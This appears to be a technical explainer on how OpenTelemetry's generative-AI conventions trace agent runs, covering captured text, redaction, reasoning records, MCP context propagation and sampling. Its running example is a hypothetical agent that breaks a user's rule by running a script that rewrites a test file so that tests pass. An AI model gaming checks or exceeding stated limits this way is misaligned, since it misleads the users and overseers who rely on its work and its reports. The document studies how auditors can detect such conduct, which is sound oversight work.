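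Backends also have their own requirements. Honeycomb requires a conversation identifier on every span to group spans into a conversation, and it lists the agent's name as required. The conventions call for the conversation identifier only when it is available, and they don't include the agent's name among the attributes for model calls. A trace can therefore follow the conventions and still appear split up on Honeycomb's agent timeline.

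### Versions and the reasons for them

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, OpenTelemetry had no conventions for language models. Makers of tracing tools invented their own during 2023 and early 2024, as Groves (2026), an engineer at Datadog, recounts in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*. OpenTelemetry formed a working group in April 2024, according to Greptime, and OpenTelemetry's *Releases* lists the earliest conventions for generative AI clients under version 1.26.0, from May 2024. According to Groves, versions 1.27 and 1.28 had nothing for tools, agents, retrieval or evaluations. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for Generative AI systems*, from the same period, advised using the conventions only in limited, non-critical workloads.

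Version 1.37 changed how traces store conversations. Its Java package is dated August 27, 2025, in the package catalogue MvnRepository. Earlier versions recorded each message as a separate event. Because a framework sends the whole conversation with each model call, the number of events grows much faster than the conversation. Suppose that an agent's prompt starts with standing instructions and the user's request, and that each step adds a tool call and its result. The *k*th model call then has 2*k* messages in its prompt and one in its reply. For a run with *n* model calls, the number of events is

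(2·1 + 1) + (2·2 + 1) + … + (2*n* + 1) = *n*² + 2*n*.

The invented run, with three model calls, would produce 15 events, and a run with 100 model calls would produce 10,200. Greptime explains that long conversations produced too many of these events, which were hard to query and to match with one another. Version 1.37 replaced them with attributes that hold the whole list of messages, so a run with 100 model calls can store its text on 100 spans. This reduces the number of records but does not remove the repetition, since each prompt still contains most of the previous one.

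The same version renamed `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a saved query for the old name doesn't match new spans.

Later versions mostly filled gaps, based on Greptime's list of their contents. Version 1.38 added the evaluation event, tool definitions and details of tool calls, and 1.39 added the conventions for MCP. Version 1.40 added the retrieval span, separate counts for cached tokens, and guidance on calculating input tokens for Anthropic's models. Version 1.41, from spring 2026, added workflows, counts of reasoning tokens and measurements for streamed responses, and split `invoke_agent` into separate definitions for remote and in-process agents.

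Version 1.41 also made the tool's name mandatory on `execute_tool` spans, because the span's own name depends on it. Datadog classed this as a breaking change. Instrumentation that had named every such span `execute_tool` no longer complied. The stricter rule helps auditors, who can learn little about a run from a list of unnamed tool calls.

### The move to a separate repository

Version 1.42.0 of the core conventions moved the definitions for generative AI, including those for OpenAI and MCP, to a separate repository, which OpenTelemetry had set up by May 22, 2026. Datadog and Wang both date the move to June. According to Datadog, the reason for the move was to let the working group make changes without waiting for releases of the core conventions, which also cover areas such as databases and Kubernetes.

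The old pages can mislead readers. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* page is now only a notice with a link, and the core repository labels the old definitions deprecated. Wang stresses that OpenTelemetry deprecated them there because they moved, and has not abandoned them.

The core conventions had reached version 1.44.0 by August 2026, but that number no longer identifies a version of the generative AI conventions. Their new repository still had no official release that month, so developers who wanted to follow the newest definitions had to cite a particular commit.

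OpenTelemetry does not appear to have released a new version of the conventions or declared them stable since then. Datadog mentions neither in its summaries of September and October 2026, but these are only a few lines each and could omit a minor release. OpenTelemetry has promised to publish migration instructions before it declares a stable version, but Greptime found no date for this.

### The opt-in variable

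After version 1.37, OpenTelemetry had to introduce new names without breaking dashboards built on the old ones. It told maintainers of instrumentation that already used version 1.36 or earlier to keep emitting the old version by default. Users can switch by setting the environment variable `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`, which makes the instrumentation emit the latest version it supports instead of the old one.

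This protects existing users, but someone who installs a package today and changes nothing may get the 2024 names. According to Groves, OpenTelemetry's own Python packages still emitted a format derived from version 1.28 by default in May 2026. He ranked them among the best implementations once the variable is set. He says there are almost two sets of conventions for now.

Suppose a company runs ten agents and sets the variable for six. A search for spans with `gen_ai.provider.name` equal to `example_ai` returns calls from only those six. The other four store the provider under `gen_ai.system`, so an investigator could wrongly conclude that they made no calls. The variable's value also doesn't specify a version of the conventions, so two packages with the same setting can follow different versions, such as 1.37 and 1.41, depending on how far their maintainers have updated them.

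Some packages avoid the problem by emitting both names. LiteLLM, for instance, includes the old `gen_ai.system` alongside the new attribute. Old and new queries then both work, but some of the data is redundant.

### OpenInference and OpenLLMetry

OpenInference, from the observability company Arize, and OpenLLMetry, from Traceloop, are the most prominent vocabularies that developers created before OpenTelemetry had a usable one. Both send their data through OpenTelemetry's protocol, so both can truthfully claim compatibility with it. Their attribute names differ, as in these examples for a tool call and a model call:

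| Fact | OpenTelemetry | OpenInference | OpenLLMetry's older names |
|---|---|---|---|
| The span is a tool call | `gen_ai.operation.name = execute_tool` | `openinference.span.kind = TOOL` | `traceloop.span.kind = tool` |
| Tool's name | `gen_ai.tool.name` | `tool.name` | `traceloop.entity.name` |
| Input tokens | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | `llm.token_count.prompt` | `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` |

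OpenLLMetry has been moving toward the OpenTelemetry conventions. Groves reports that it began renaming its attributes in early 2026 and by May had finished the packages for OpenAI, Anthropic, Bedrock and Gemini, but not the others. It also emitted the old names for compatibility, and in places it used the new attribute for messages but did not structure the value as the conventions prescribe. In the abstract of his talk, Groves contrasts this mixture with OpenInference, which emitted no `gen_ai` attributes.

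An add-on inside the program can translate spans before export, or a backend can translate them on arrival. Anhaia (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, mentions that Langfuse and Arize's Phoenix both convert `gen_ai` data into their own data models. This does little harm if the data stays there, but it causes problems when rewritten spans are sent elsewhere. According to Groves, OpenInference's adapter for frameworks that already emit the 1.37 attributes replaces them with `llm` attributes. If a company also sends those spans to a backend that supports only OpenTelemetry's names, that backend cannot interpret them, even though the framework recorded them correctly.

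Other losses are harder to repair. Groves found that OpenLIT, another set of instrumentation packages, stored tool calls as attributes of the parent span instead of as child spans. For the invented run, the trace would show that the agent had called the shell, but it would lack separate start and end times for the two commands, and renaming attributes later could not restore them. Spring AI, a Java framework, had a problem that is easy to fix once someone notices it. It used the right names but sent every value as text, so a backend has to convert "4200" into a number before it can add up tokens.

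Some categories may also have no match in the other convention. OpenInference has a span kind for guardrails, which are checks that can block a model's input or output, but OpenTelemetry's version 1.40.0 has no equivalent operation name. A translator has to drop the label, keep it under its old name or choose a broader category. The choice may matter a great deal to an auditor who needs to know whether a step was a safety check.

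Groves works for a company that competes with several of those he ranks. He calls the ranking personal, and it covers software as of May 2026. Still, the faults he lists are specific enough that readers can check them in the raw spans, as he recommends. He gives high marks to several frameworks, including Pydantic AI, Amazon's Strands and Microsoft's agent framework, all of which follow the newer conventions without an add-on.

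The OpenTelemetry Collector, which receives, processes and forwards telemetry, can now do much of the translation. Datadog reported in May 2026 that a new component converts attributes from both rival vocabularies, so teams don't have to change their instrumentation. According to Dash0, another observability vendor, the component also matches up operation names and re-encodes finish reasons and messages. It cannot supply data that the original package didn't record.

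Arize has proposed donating OpenInference's instrumentation code to OpenTelemetry. The proposal excludes OpenInference's vocabulary, and OpenTelemetry's conventions would remain the standard. If OpenTelemetry accepts the proposal, it will gain code that supports LangChain, OpenAI, Anthropic and others and is downloaded millions of times a month.

### Adopting an unfinished standard

The main argument for adopting the conventions now is that the alternatives are no more settled. A team that rejects `gen_ai` names because they may change has to use a vendor's names, which may also change, as OpenLLMetry's did. Vendors can also be acquired. Anhaia notes that the database company ClickHouse bought Langfuse in January 2026 and that Cisco announced plans in April to buy Galileo, another observability company. He concludes that teams should tie their instrumentation to a standard and treat the backend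 as replaceable. He adds that the core attributes have kept the same basic form since version 1.37, and Greptime also calls adoption a reasonable bet.

The conventions also have practical benefits. Eom, Groves and colleagues, writing for Datadog in *Datadog Agent Observability natively supports OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, argue that companies can send agent data through the pipeline they already use for other software, which lets them remove sensitive data before it leaves their network. Datadog gains from adoption of the conventions because it sells a product that reads them, but the benefit is real for companies that already have such a pipeline, though smaller for those that would have to build one.

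One reason to wait is that versions 1.37 and 1.41 made breaking changes. A team that keeps traces for a long time ends up with several formats in one store, and every search over the whole period has to handle all of them. Some companies also forbid pre-release software in production. Last9's *OTel Updates* describes how a package with stable code can stay in pre-release because it uses experimental conventions, so these companies may have to wait. In 2025, OpenTelemetry proposed changing this practice.

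Adoption may also fail without anyone noticing. Groves has met teams that believed they were emitting version 1.37 but were sending older or nonstandard data. Dash0 similarly complains that a library's claim to support generative AI can mean very different things.

The case for adoption seems stronger for debugging and cost tracking. A team can start with the attributes that have changed least, such as the operation, the models and the token counts, and a broken chart is usually easy to repair. Wang advises adopting the conventions while keeping track of versions. In practice, this means fixing the instrumentation package versions, storing the convention version with each trace, and inspecting a few raw spans after every upgrade.

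The version matters even more for records that somebody may need to interpret years later, because without it a missing `gen_ai.provider.name` could mean either that the instrumentation failed or that it followed an older rule. A team that keeps such records might reasonably preserve the original spans and translate only copies. Waiting for a stable release would not help a team that mainly wants to catch cases like the rewritten test file, because stabilizing the current attributes would keep their names from changing but would not add an attribute for the files that a tool changed.

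## What is recorded of prompts, tool results and reasoning

OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the text of prompts, model outputs, tool arguments and tool results unless someone opts in to recording it, which is called content capture. The default trace of the invented run therefore has neither the user's rule about the test file nor the command that led the agent to break it. Without content capture, a reviewer can count and time an agent's steps but can't read what they contained.

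### Why the text is opt-in

An early version of the conventions, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, let instrumentation capture prompts and completions as long as users could turn the capture off. OpenTelemetry required this option because people may type personal information that they don't want in a telemetry backend, prompts can be very large, and sending so much data may slow the application down. In the newer conventions, OpenTelemetry advises against capturing text by default, and also cites storage costs, regulation, and the need to give different people access to operational data and to user data.

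The opt-in rule also covers system instructions, the definitions of the tools available to the model, and the queries and results of document searches. A reviewer can use the tool definitions to see what else the agent could have done. For search results, the conventions specify only an identifier and a relevance score per document, so a reviewer may see which documents the agent retrieved but not their text, even when capture is on.

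An agent's text is riskier to store than a chatbot's because tools bring in data that the user never typed. Apache's *Agent Runtime Trace* gives examples of what can leak into a trace, including an API key in the agent's input and an OAuth token (a credential for acting on someone's account) in a tool's output. The same secret can also be stored many times. If an agent reads a configuration file containing a database password, the password enters the tool's result and then the prompt of every later model call. In a run with 100 model calls, a password read after the tenth would end up on 91 spans (the tool's own and those of the 90 later model calls) unless the framework condenses the conversation first.

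### Where the text goes and who can read it

OpenTelemetry offers application developers three modes:

1. **No text.** This is the default. Nobody can read the conversation in the trace, although the model provider or the agent's own session files may still hold a copy.
2. **Text on the span.** Attributes hold the messages, so anyone with access to the traces can read them, as Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* points out. That may include every engineer who looks into slow requests. OpenTelemetry considers this mode suitable where the volume is manageable and the storage complies with any privacy rules that apply, such as in tests before release.
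3. **Text in separate storage.** The application uploads the text elsewhere and puts a reference to it on the span. The store has its own access list, so an engineer can see that a call took 21 seconds while only a few authorized people can open the messages. OpenTelemetry recommends this mode for production systems with sensitive data or a lot of it.

Greptime claims that most teams end up with separate storage in production, but it gives no figures and sells a database that can serve as the store. OpenTelemetry has not yet defined a common way to write the reference from a trace to the stored text, so a backend may not be able to follow a reference that another vendor's software wrote. A reviewer needs access to both the store and the backend, and the store may delete the text before the backend deletes the trace.

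An application can supply a hook, a function that the instrumentation calls with the messages before writing them anywhere. The hook can upload the text to a separate store. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, it should run even for traces that sampling discards, so the store can hold the text of a run that has no trace. The hook can also change the messages, for instance to remove passwords, and the instrumentation should then record the changed version. The conventions do not call for the hook to mark its changes, so the input message on a span may differ from what the model received without any indication.

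### What products record by default

Vendors can depart from OpenTelemetry's default, and several do. The defaults below come from documentation by Anthropic, Cloudflare, Sentry (*Data Privacy*) and others, and from the package page of *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation*.

| Product | Text by default? | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No, only lengths and sizes | Separate variables for prompts, responses, tool details and tool output |
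| Think, on Cloudflare | No | Turn on `storeMessages` and `storeTools` |
| Cloudflare's wrapper for the AI SDK | No | Turn on the same two options |
| Flue, on Cloudflare | Yes: messages, system instructions, tool definitions, arguments and results | Set `content` to false |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes: inputs and outputs of model and function calls | Set `trace_include_sensitive_data` to false |
| Sentry's agent integrations | Yes: prompts, responses, tool arguments and results | Turn off generative AI inputs and outputs under `dataCollection` |
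| *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation* | Yes: prompts and completions | Set `TRACELOOP_TRACE_CONTENT` to false |

A product's name or host doesn't reliably show whether it records text by default. The last package in the table has OpenTelemetry in its name but records text by default. Think and Flue both run on Cloudflare, but only Flue records text by default, so a developer who moves an agent from Think to Flue starts storing customers' messages without choosing to.

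Defaults also change between versions. Before version 3.0 of its Python library, Sentry treated model and tool text as personal information and omitted it unless the developer opted in. A team that upgrades without changing its settings may therefore start sending its users' prompts to Sentry. Traces recorded before the upgrade will still lack the text, which a later reviewer could mistake for a fault.

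Another program's installer can also reverse a default. LangWatch, an observability vendor, has a setup command for Claude Code that turns on four content settings, on the grounds that "the content is what makes a trace worth reading". This is reasonable for a developer who chose LangWatch to read traces, but a colleague who knows only Claude Code's documentation would wrongly assume that the traces leave out prompts. Claude Code does ignore telemetry export settings in a repository's own configuration files, so opening somebody else's repository can't start a capture or determine where the data goes.

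Turning off text recording doesn't make a trace anonymous. Claude Code's telemetry includes the user's email address if the user signed in with a Claude account. Apache still records the keys used in data-store operations and the full message and traceback of any error when its setting for leaving out text is on. A key could contain a customer's name, and error messages often quote the input that caused the error.

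### One shell call with text off and on

In the invented run, the second shell call ran the repair script. With text off, its span has only the first four attributes below. The command and the printed result appear only with text on:

```
execute_tool shell           INTERNAL    13.6–35.0 s
     gen_ai.operation.name = execute_tool
     gen_ai.tool.name = shell
     gen_ai.tool.type = function
     gen_ai.tool.call.id = call_2
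     gen_ai.tool.call.arguments = {"command": "./scripts/repair_dates.sh"}
     gen_ai.tool.call.result = {"output": "12 passed, 0 failed"}
```

Even the full span doesn't mention the test file, but it leads a reviewer to `repair_dates.sh`. The reviewer can read there that the script starts a program that rewrites test files, and suspect what happened. This works only if the repository still has the version of the script that the agent ran, and even then reading it doesn't confirm what the script did during that run.

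To judge the command, the reviewer also needs the user's rule, which is recorded in the input messages of the model calls, not on the shell span. Claude Code has separate settings for recording the user's prompt, the details of tool calls and tool output. A security team that wants to search for dangerous commands might turn on only the tool details. It would then have the command that broke the rule but not the rule itself, and without the rule, running a repair script looks harmless.

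Traces record less text for failed tool calls than for successful ones. OpenTelemetry defines the result attribute for tool calls that succeed. Claude Code likewise adds a tool's output to the trace only when the call succeeds. If tool details are turned on, it puts the error message in a separate log event. The span for a test command that exits with an error may therefore contain no output, although that is often the output a developer wants to read.

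### Truncation, redaction and hashing

Software often keeps only part of the text, or a substitute for it. Each treatment limits what a reviewer can establish.

Claude Code truncates most attributes at 60 KB, but its log of tool arguments shortens any value over 512 characters and keeps only about 4,000 characters in total. Claude Code records the full shell command in a separate field. Cloudflare also limits the size of spans and warns that its limits may change.

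A reviewer can use a truncated output to confirm that something happened, but not to rule it out. If the first 60 KB of a script's output includes a line about rewriting the test file, the reviewer has evidence of the change, but if it doesn't, the line could be in the missing part. Without a marker showing the cut, the reviewer may also mistake a shortened output for a complete one. Claude Code adds a marker and the original length whenever it cuts a tool's output, so the reviewer knows how much is missing.

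Truncation damages prompts most because they grow during a run. If each step adds 4 KB to a prompt and the limit is 60 KB, the prompt passes the limit after about 15 steps. If the software keeps the beginning, every later record has the same first 60 KB and none of the new messages. The new tool results may still be on their own spans, but the record no longer shows exactly what the model was given when it chose its next action.

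OpenTelemetry's conventions allow shortening individual messages while keeping each one, with its role, in the list. Claude Code can also store complete request and response bodies separately, by writing them to files and recording only the path. The files are first saved on the machine running Claude Code, so the organization has to collect them before reviewers on other machines can open them.

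Redaction replaces text with a placeholder. For instance, when an organization exports its Claude Code settings, a rule that forbids reading certain files appears as `Read([REDACTED])`. A reviewer can tell that the rule existed but not which files it covered, and so cannot determine whether an agent broke it. Removing only the secrets loses much less useful information. The trace of the invented run would be just as useful without its passwords, but a reviewer would need the file paths to settle the user's complaint.

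It is hard to remove every secret, though. Some tools look for patterns such as credit card numbers, and others delete whole attributes by name. According to an earlier version of Sentry's *Data Privacy*, the company's automatic scrubbing removed card numbers and passwords from most data but did not by default cover AI text attributes such as `gen_ai.prompt`. Claude Code now records the same prompt in its log events under two names, `prompt` and `prompt_text`, and Anthropic tells administrators to include both in any deletion rule. A rule written before the second name existed would leave that copy of the prompt in place. The same can happen when an instrumentation package switches to a newer version of OpenTelemetry's conventions.

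Hashing turns text into a short, fixed-length value that is always the same for the same text and, in practice, different for any other. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, describe a tracing tool that records a short preview and a SHA-256 hash of each message between agents, and optionally of tool arguments and model inputs. Matching hashes show that one agent received exactly what another sent. The hash can also be used to check whether a text produced later is the original message, but not to recover a message that nobody kept. The main attributes listed in the paper include no hash of a tool's result, so there would be no hash to check the repair script's output against.

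Hashes of short texts are easy to reverse by guessing. Anthropic leaves the hash of an organization's Claude Code settings out of the telemetry unless an administrator opts in, because somebody could hash likely policies until one matched. Shell commands are often even shorter. Anyone with a list of the scripts in the invented run's repository could hash the command for each one and soon identify `repair_dates.sh`. This would help an auditor who had lost the text, but it also means that hashing doesn't keep a command secret, and the preview beside the hash may reveal it without any guessing.

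Small differences in format, such as one extra space, produce a completely different hash. Before hashing the settings, Claude Code sorts their names and removes the spaces between them, so that two machines with the same policy get the same hash. A tracing tool that hashes tool arguments needs a similar rule, or a reviewer with the right command could fail to match it to the recorded hash.

### Recorded reasoning

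Many models generate reasoning, text in which they work through a problem before they answer or call a tool. In the invented run, the reasoning would be the natural place to look for why the model chose the repair script and whether it considered the test file.

Traces often don't include the text of the model's reasoning. Some providers return only a summary, or an encrypted version that the framework can send back with the next request but can't read. The trace may then contain only a count of reasoning tokens, which the conventions call `gen_ai.usage.reasoning.output_tokens`. If 40 of the 60 output tokens in the second model call were reasoning, a reviewer would learn that the model reasoned briefly before calling the script, but not what it reasoned about.

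Claude Code has a setting that exports the full body of every request and response, including the system prompt, the conversation and all tool results, but Anthropic always removes the model's reasoning, which it calls extended thinking. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning may not work either, since Anthropic's API has a category of refusals named `reasoning_extraction`. Cloudflare's session replay can show reasoning next to the messages and tool calls if the developer records them, though it may cut long passages. A team that expects to review reasoning should inspect a raw trace from its own combination of model and framework to see whether it contains the full text, a summary or only a number.

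A summary of the model's reasoning is weaker evidence than the full text, because a reviewer can't tell what it omits. For example, if the model reasoned that the script might touch the test file and decided to run it anyway, a summary such as "Found a script that repairs date handling" would be accurate but would omit that the model knew of the risk.

Like the closing message, the full reasoning text is generated by the model, and the instrumentation can verify only that the model produced it. A passage that mentions the test file is good evidence that the risk was in the model's context when it chose its command. If no passage mentions the file, the model may still have taken it into account, because a model need not write down everything that influences its output. A stated reason, such as "the script is the quickest fix", may not be what led to the call. A developer could test this by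 rerunning the agent several times with that reason removed, for example with a script that takes an hour, and checking whether the model still chooses the script.

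## Joining the records of one run, and losing some of them

In the invented run, one process on one machine wrote every span. Other agents call tools on remote servers, hand work to other agents or start jobs that outlast the run, and each program involved may write its own spans. A backend can arrange these spans in one tree only if they share a trace identifier. Some spans never reach the backend because OpenTelemetry's software discards them to limit volume and memory use, or loses them when a process dies.

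### The traceparent header

Context propagation means passing the trace identifier to another process so that its spans join the same trace. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* describes two steps: the sender's instrumentation injects the identifiers into the request, and the receiver's instrumentation extracts them. For web requests, the default format comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes standards for the web. W3C's *Trace Context* (2019) defines a header called `traceparent`, which has four fields separated by hyphens:

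```
00-7c1e09b54d2f4a86b3e0d9157fa2c648-91f3a7c20be45d68-01
```

| Field | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | Version of the header's format |
| Trace identifier | `7c1e…c648` | 16 bytes, the same for every span in the trace |
| Parent identifier | `91f3…5d68` | 8 bytes, the sender's span for this request |
| Flags | `01` | Eight on/off settings, of which version 00 uses only one, `sampled`: the sender may have recorded this trace |

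The receiver's instrumentation starts a span with the same trace identifier and records the third field as that span's parent. If the receiver calls another service, its instrumentation sends a new header with the same trace identifier and puts the receiver's span identifier in the third field. Google Cloud says its tracing product rebuilds the tree from these identifiers. Instrumentation libraries usually handle this, so most developers never see the header.

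A receiver can't always use the header. For example, W3C requires receivers to ignore a header whose trace identifier is all zeros, and advises them to start a new trace if they can't read the version.

Many programs ignore the header. Suppose an agent calls a ticket service, which calls a billing service, and the ticket service has no instrumentation. If the ticket service drops the header, the billing service starts a new trace, and a viewer shows two unconnected traces. Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Context Propagation* describes the result as disconnected fragments, one per service. If the ticket service instead copies the header unchanged into its own request, the billing span appears directly under the agent's span, and a reader would think the agent had called the billing service itself.

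OpenObserve, an observability vendor, treats two trace identifiers for one request as a sign that propagation failed. This test requires already knowing that both spans belong to the same request, for instance because they contain the same order number.

Spans that share a trace identifier can still be stored in different places. W3C gives the example of a client and a server that use different tracing vendors. Each vendor stores only its own customer's spans, so a reader needs access to both stores to see the whole tree.

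### A tool call on an MCP server

Tools on MCP servers had this problem when the protocol spread in 2025: as Greptime explains, the agent produced one trace and the server another. Take an agent that closes a support ticket through an MCP server run by another team. Without propagation, the two programs produce these traces, with times in seconds from the start of the run:

```
Trace 7c1e…c648   (from the agent)
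invoke_agent ticket-agent           INTERNAL   0.0–9.6
├── chat example-model              CLIENT     0.1–3.0
├── tools/call close_ticket         CLIENT     3.1–5.4
└── chat example-model              CLIENT     5.5–9.5

Trace e42b…07d1   (from the MCP server)
tools/call close_ticket             SERVER     3.2–5.3
└── UPDATE tickets                  CLIENT     3.4–5.1
```

The agent's trace shows that the agent called `close_ticket`, but the database change appears only in the server's trace, which doesn't identify the agent that asked for it. The times match well here, but they wouldn't be enough to show which agent caused the change if another agent had closed a ticket in the same second.

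The MCP conventions from version 1.39 include a way to join the two traces. The client's instrumentation puts the trace context in `_meta`, a field for metadata in MCP requests:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "close_ticket",
    "arguments": { "ticket": "4417" },
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-7c1e09b54d2f4a86b3e0d9157fa2c648-91f3a7c20be45d68-01"
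    }
  }
}
```

The server's instrumentation reads the value and starts its span with `91f3…5d68`, the client's span, as the parent. The result is one trace:

```
Trace 7c1e…c648
invoke_agent ticket-agent           INTERNAL   0.0–9.6
├── chat example-model              CLIENT     0.1–3.0
├── tools/call close_ticket         CLIENT     3.1–5.4
│   └── tools/call close_ticket     SERVER     3.2–5.3
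│       └── UPDATE tickets          CLIENT     3.4–5.1
└── chat example-model              CLIENT     5.5–9.5
```

Framework instrumentation may already have produced an `execute_tool` span for the same call. According to Greptime, MCP instrumentation that detects this should add its attributes to the existing span instead of creating another. Otherwise, a query that counts tool calls would count the call twice.

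The context travels in the message because many MCP servers run on the same machine as the agent and exchange text with it through standard input and output, which have no HTTP headers. OpenObserve notes that this method works for both local and remote servers.

The Model Context Protocol project added the key names to its specification in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Several libraries already used them, but the names needed an exception because MCP normally calls for a prefix on keys in `_meta`. In its proposal for the change, the project warns that some developers might otherwise write `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`. A server that looks for `traceparent` would then find nothing and start a new trace.

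The project says that, with the names fixed, a trace can follow a tool call from the application through the client library and the server to whatever the server calls, and appear as a single tree. This works only if every program along the way reads the key and sends its spans to the same backend. A company that offers a public MCP server would normally send the server's spans to its own backend, so the agent's owner would still see only the client's span.

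Support also depends on the library's version and configuration. Kludex (2026), who proposed adding tracing to MCP's Python library, explains that it records spans only if the developer also configures OpenTelemetry's SDK, the software that processes and exports them. A server running the newest version might therefore produce no spans. According to the documentation for Amazon's agent framework, Strands Agents (*strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation*), version 2 of the Python library passes on the trace context itself. For version 1, Strands alters the library's private functions while the program runs, but on the server side this works only for servers in the agent's own process. Teams running a version 1 server in a separate process have to instrument it themselves.

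Joining traces this way requires the server to trust its callers. OpenTelemetry warns that an attacker can send forged headers, and advises developers to consider ignoring or cleaning context from untrusted sources. A caller with a forged `traceparent` could make its own request look like part of another agent's run, which could lead investigators to blame the wrong agent.

### Sub-agents and separate logs

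A sub-agent that runs in the same process as its parent is usually easy to trace, because the instrumentation keeps track of the current span and attaches new spans to it. A sub-agent in another process has to receive the trace context with its task.

The tracing tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues puts the context in the message that one agent sends to another. It records a span for sending and another for receiving, each with both agents' identifiers and the message's identifier. If the context is lost, a reader can still match the two spans by the message identifier.

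The researchers used the tool to delay the handoff from a planning agent to a coding agent by one second. In ChatDev, a system in which several agents develop software together, runs took 59.2 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was 6.6 seconds. A few very long runs probably raised the average, and some of the extra time may be unrelated to the delay, since agents often do the same task differently each time. A developer could investigate by comparing the normal and delayed traces one handoff at a time, since they have the same structure.

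A system can instead leave the joining to whoever reads the records. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system of six agents that answer questions from engineers who run IT systems, such as what a set of servers costs and how to reduce the bill. One agent, the orchestrator, splits each request into parts and sends them to the others using Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for delegating tasks between agents. Five of the six agents record their model calls and tool calls with software built on OpenTelemetry, but each writes to its own log.

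Siddharth and colleagues can tell from these logs how long each agent took and which model call led to a wrong answer. But to follow a request from one agent to the next, someone has to join the logs by hand. The team says the missing step is passing the trace context over A2A.

Joining records by hand gets harder when the system is busy. Suppose two engineers ask similar cost questions a few seconds apart. Four agents besides the orchestrator keep logs, and each of their logs would have two sets of entries that could belong to either question. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to match the entries to the questions, and only one is right.

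The sixth agent, which generates schemas (descriptions of the data in each source), isn't on the paper's list of agents that record their work, so propagation would not help with it. In the paper's cost-analysis workflow, this agent acts straight after the orchestrator splits the request, and the later agents rely on what it finds. If it described a data source wrongly, the other agents' logs would show the consequences but not the mistake.

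### Background jobs and later sessions

An agent can also start work that continues after its run has ended, such as a long data import. SigNoz, another observability vendor, shows how to keep such a job in the same trace. The program that requests the job puts the trace context in the message it queues, and the program that carries out the job extracts the context and continues the trace. The job's span then appears under the span that queued it, even if the job ran hours later. This can look odd in a viewer, since a 0.2-second span might have a child that lasted three hours.

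Developers can use a span link instead. The job starts its own trace, and its root span has a link containing the trace and span identifiers of the request that caused it. A span can have only one parent but many links, so this also works for a job that serves several runs, such as a nightly summary of 40 runs. Links also suit a server that doesn't trust its callers, because the server can keep its own trace and still record the origin each caller claimed.

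The later span stores the link, which points back to the earlier one. By the time the job starts, the agent's span has usually ended and been sent to the backend, so nobody can add a link to it. A reader who opens the job's trace can find the agent's run, but a reader who opens the agent's trace will miss the job unless the backend also searches for links that point to the agent's trace.

Neither method suits a conversation that a user resumes the next day. Each new request normally starts a new trace, and a search for the conversation identifier connects the traces. Every process that writes spans, including remote ones, needs that identifier. OpenTelemetry can pass it along in baggage, a set of named values that travels with the trace context, and MCP now also allows a `baggage` key in `_meta`. The receiving program still has to copy the value onto its own spans. OpenTelemetry advises against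 putting sensitive data in baggage, because the data can end up in logs or reach an untrusted service.

MCP's session identifier has become less useful for joining the records of a run. The conventions include an attribute for it, `mcp.session.id`, but according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 revision removed sessions from the core protocol. A dashboard that groups tool calls by MCP session may therefore show nothing for servers that have adopted the revision.

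### Sampling

Dapper sampled traces, keeping only a fraction of them, but by default a program that uses OpenTelemetry's software records every trace it starts. For traces that began elsewhere, it follows the `sampled` flag in the header. Teams turn on sampling mainly to reduce the volume of data. In the system that Siddharth and colleagues describe, one agent recommends which traces to delete to reduce storage costs, and it asks the user before applying a policy.

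The method with the least overhead is head sampling, where the team's software chooses at the start of a trace whether to keep it. The choice can't depend on what the agent does, because the agent hasn't done anything yet. Suppose a company keeps traces for 10% of runs this way, and its agents complete 10,000 runs in a month and break a user's rule in ten of them. On average, one of the ten will have a trace, and the chance that none will is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the user states the rule in one run and the agent breaks it in a later one, the chance of having both traces is only 1%.

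With the other method, tail sampling, the tracing system decides whether to keep a trace once most or all of it has arrived. A team can then keep every trace that contains an error or took unusually long, along with a small random share of the rest. This works well for debugging, but agent runs cause two problems.

One limit of these rules is that they can use only what the trace contains. All six spans of the invented run have the status "Unset", so a rule that keeps traces with errors would discard the run in which the agent broke the user's restriction.

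The other problem is that the OpenTelemetry Collector may decide whether to keep a trace before the run ends. By default, its tail-sampling component decides 30 seconds after the trace's first span arrives. In the invented run, the first span to finish is the model call that ends at 4.2 seconds. It reaches the Collector within about five seconds of ending, so the decision comes roughly 34 to 39 seconds into the run. The agent's own span ends at 39.2 seconds, too late to affect the decision, and the span for the repair script ends at 35.0 seconds and may also be too late. For an agent that works for hours, the Collector would decide from the first few steps. An operator can set a longer wait, but the Collector must then hold every unfinished run in memory.

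W3C also warns that traces end up in fragments when each component makes its own sampling decision. If an agent, an MCP server and a database service each independently keep half of all traces, then on average all three keep 12.5% of traces (0.5³), all three discard another 12.5%, and the remaining 75% are partial. With five such services, only about 3% of traces would be complete. A reader can't tell a partial trace from one produced by a broken tracing setup.

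Services can avoid this by following the `sampled` flag, as OpenTelemetry's default sampler does. They can also decide from the trace identifier, for example by keeping a trace if its identifier falls in the lower half of the possible range. All three services have the same identifier, so they keep the same traces. This works only if the identifiers are random, and some systems build part of the identifier from the time or the machine's name. Level 2, the next version of W3C's standard, adds a `random-trace-id` flag that lets a program declare that its identifiers are random. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) still listed Level 2 as planned work.

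An MCP server with default settings follows the caller's sampling flag. If an agent's developers keep 10% of traces, the server will also record only 10% of that agent's calls, even if its owner wants a record of every call. W3C treats the flag as a recommendation, partly because a caller could misuse it or have a bug, so a server owner who needs a full record should override it.

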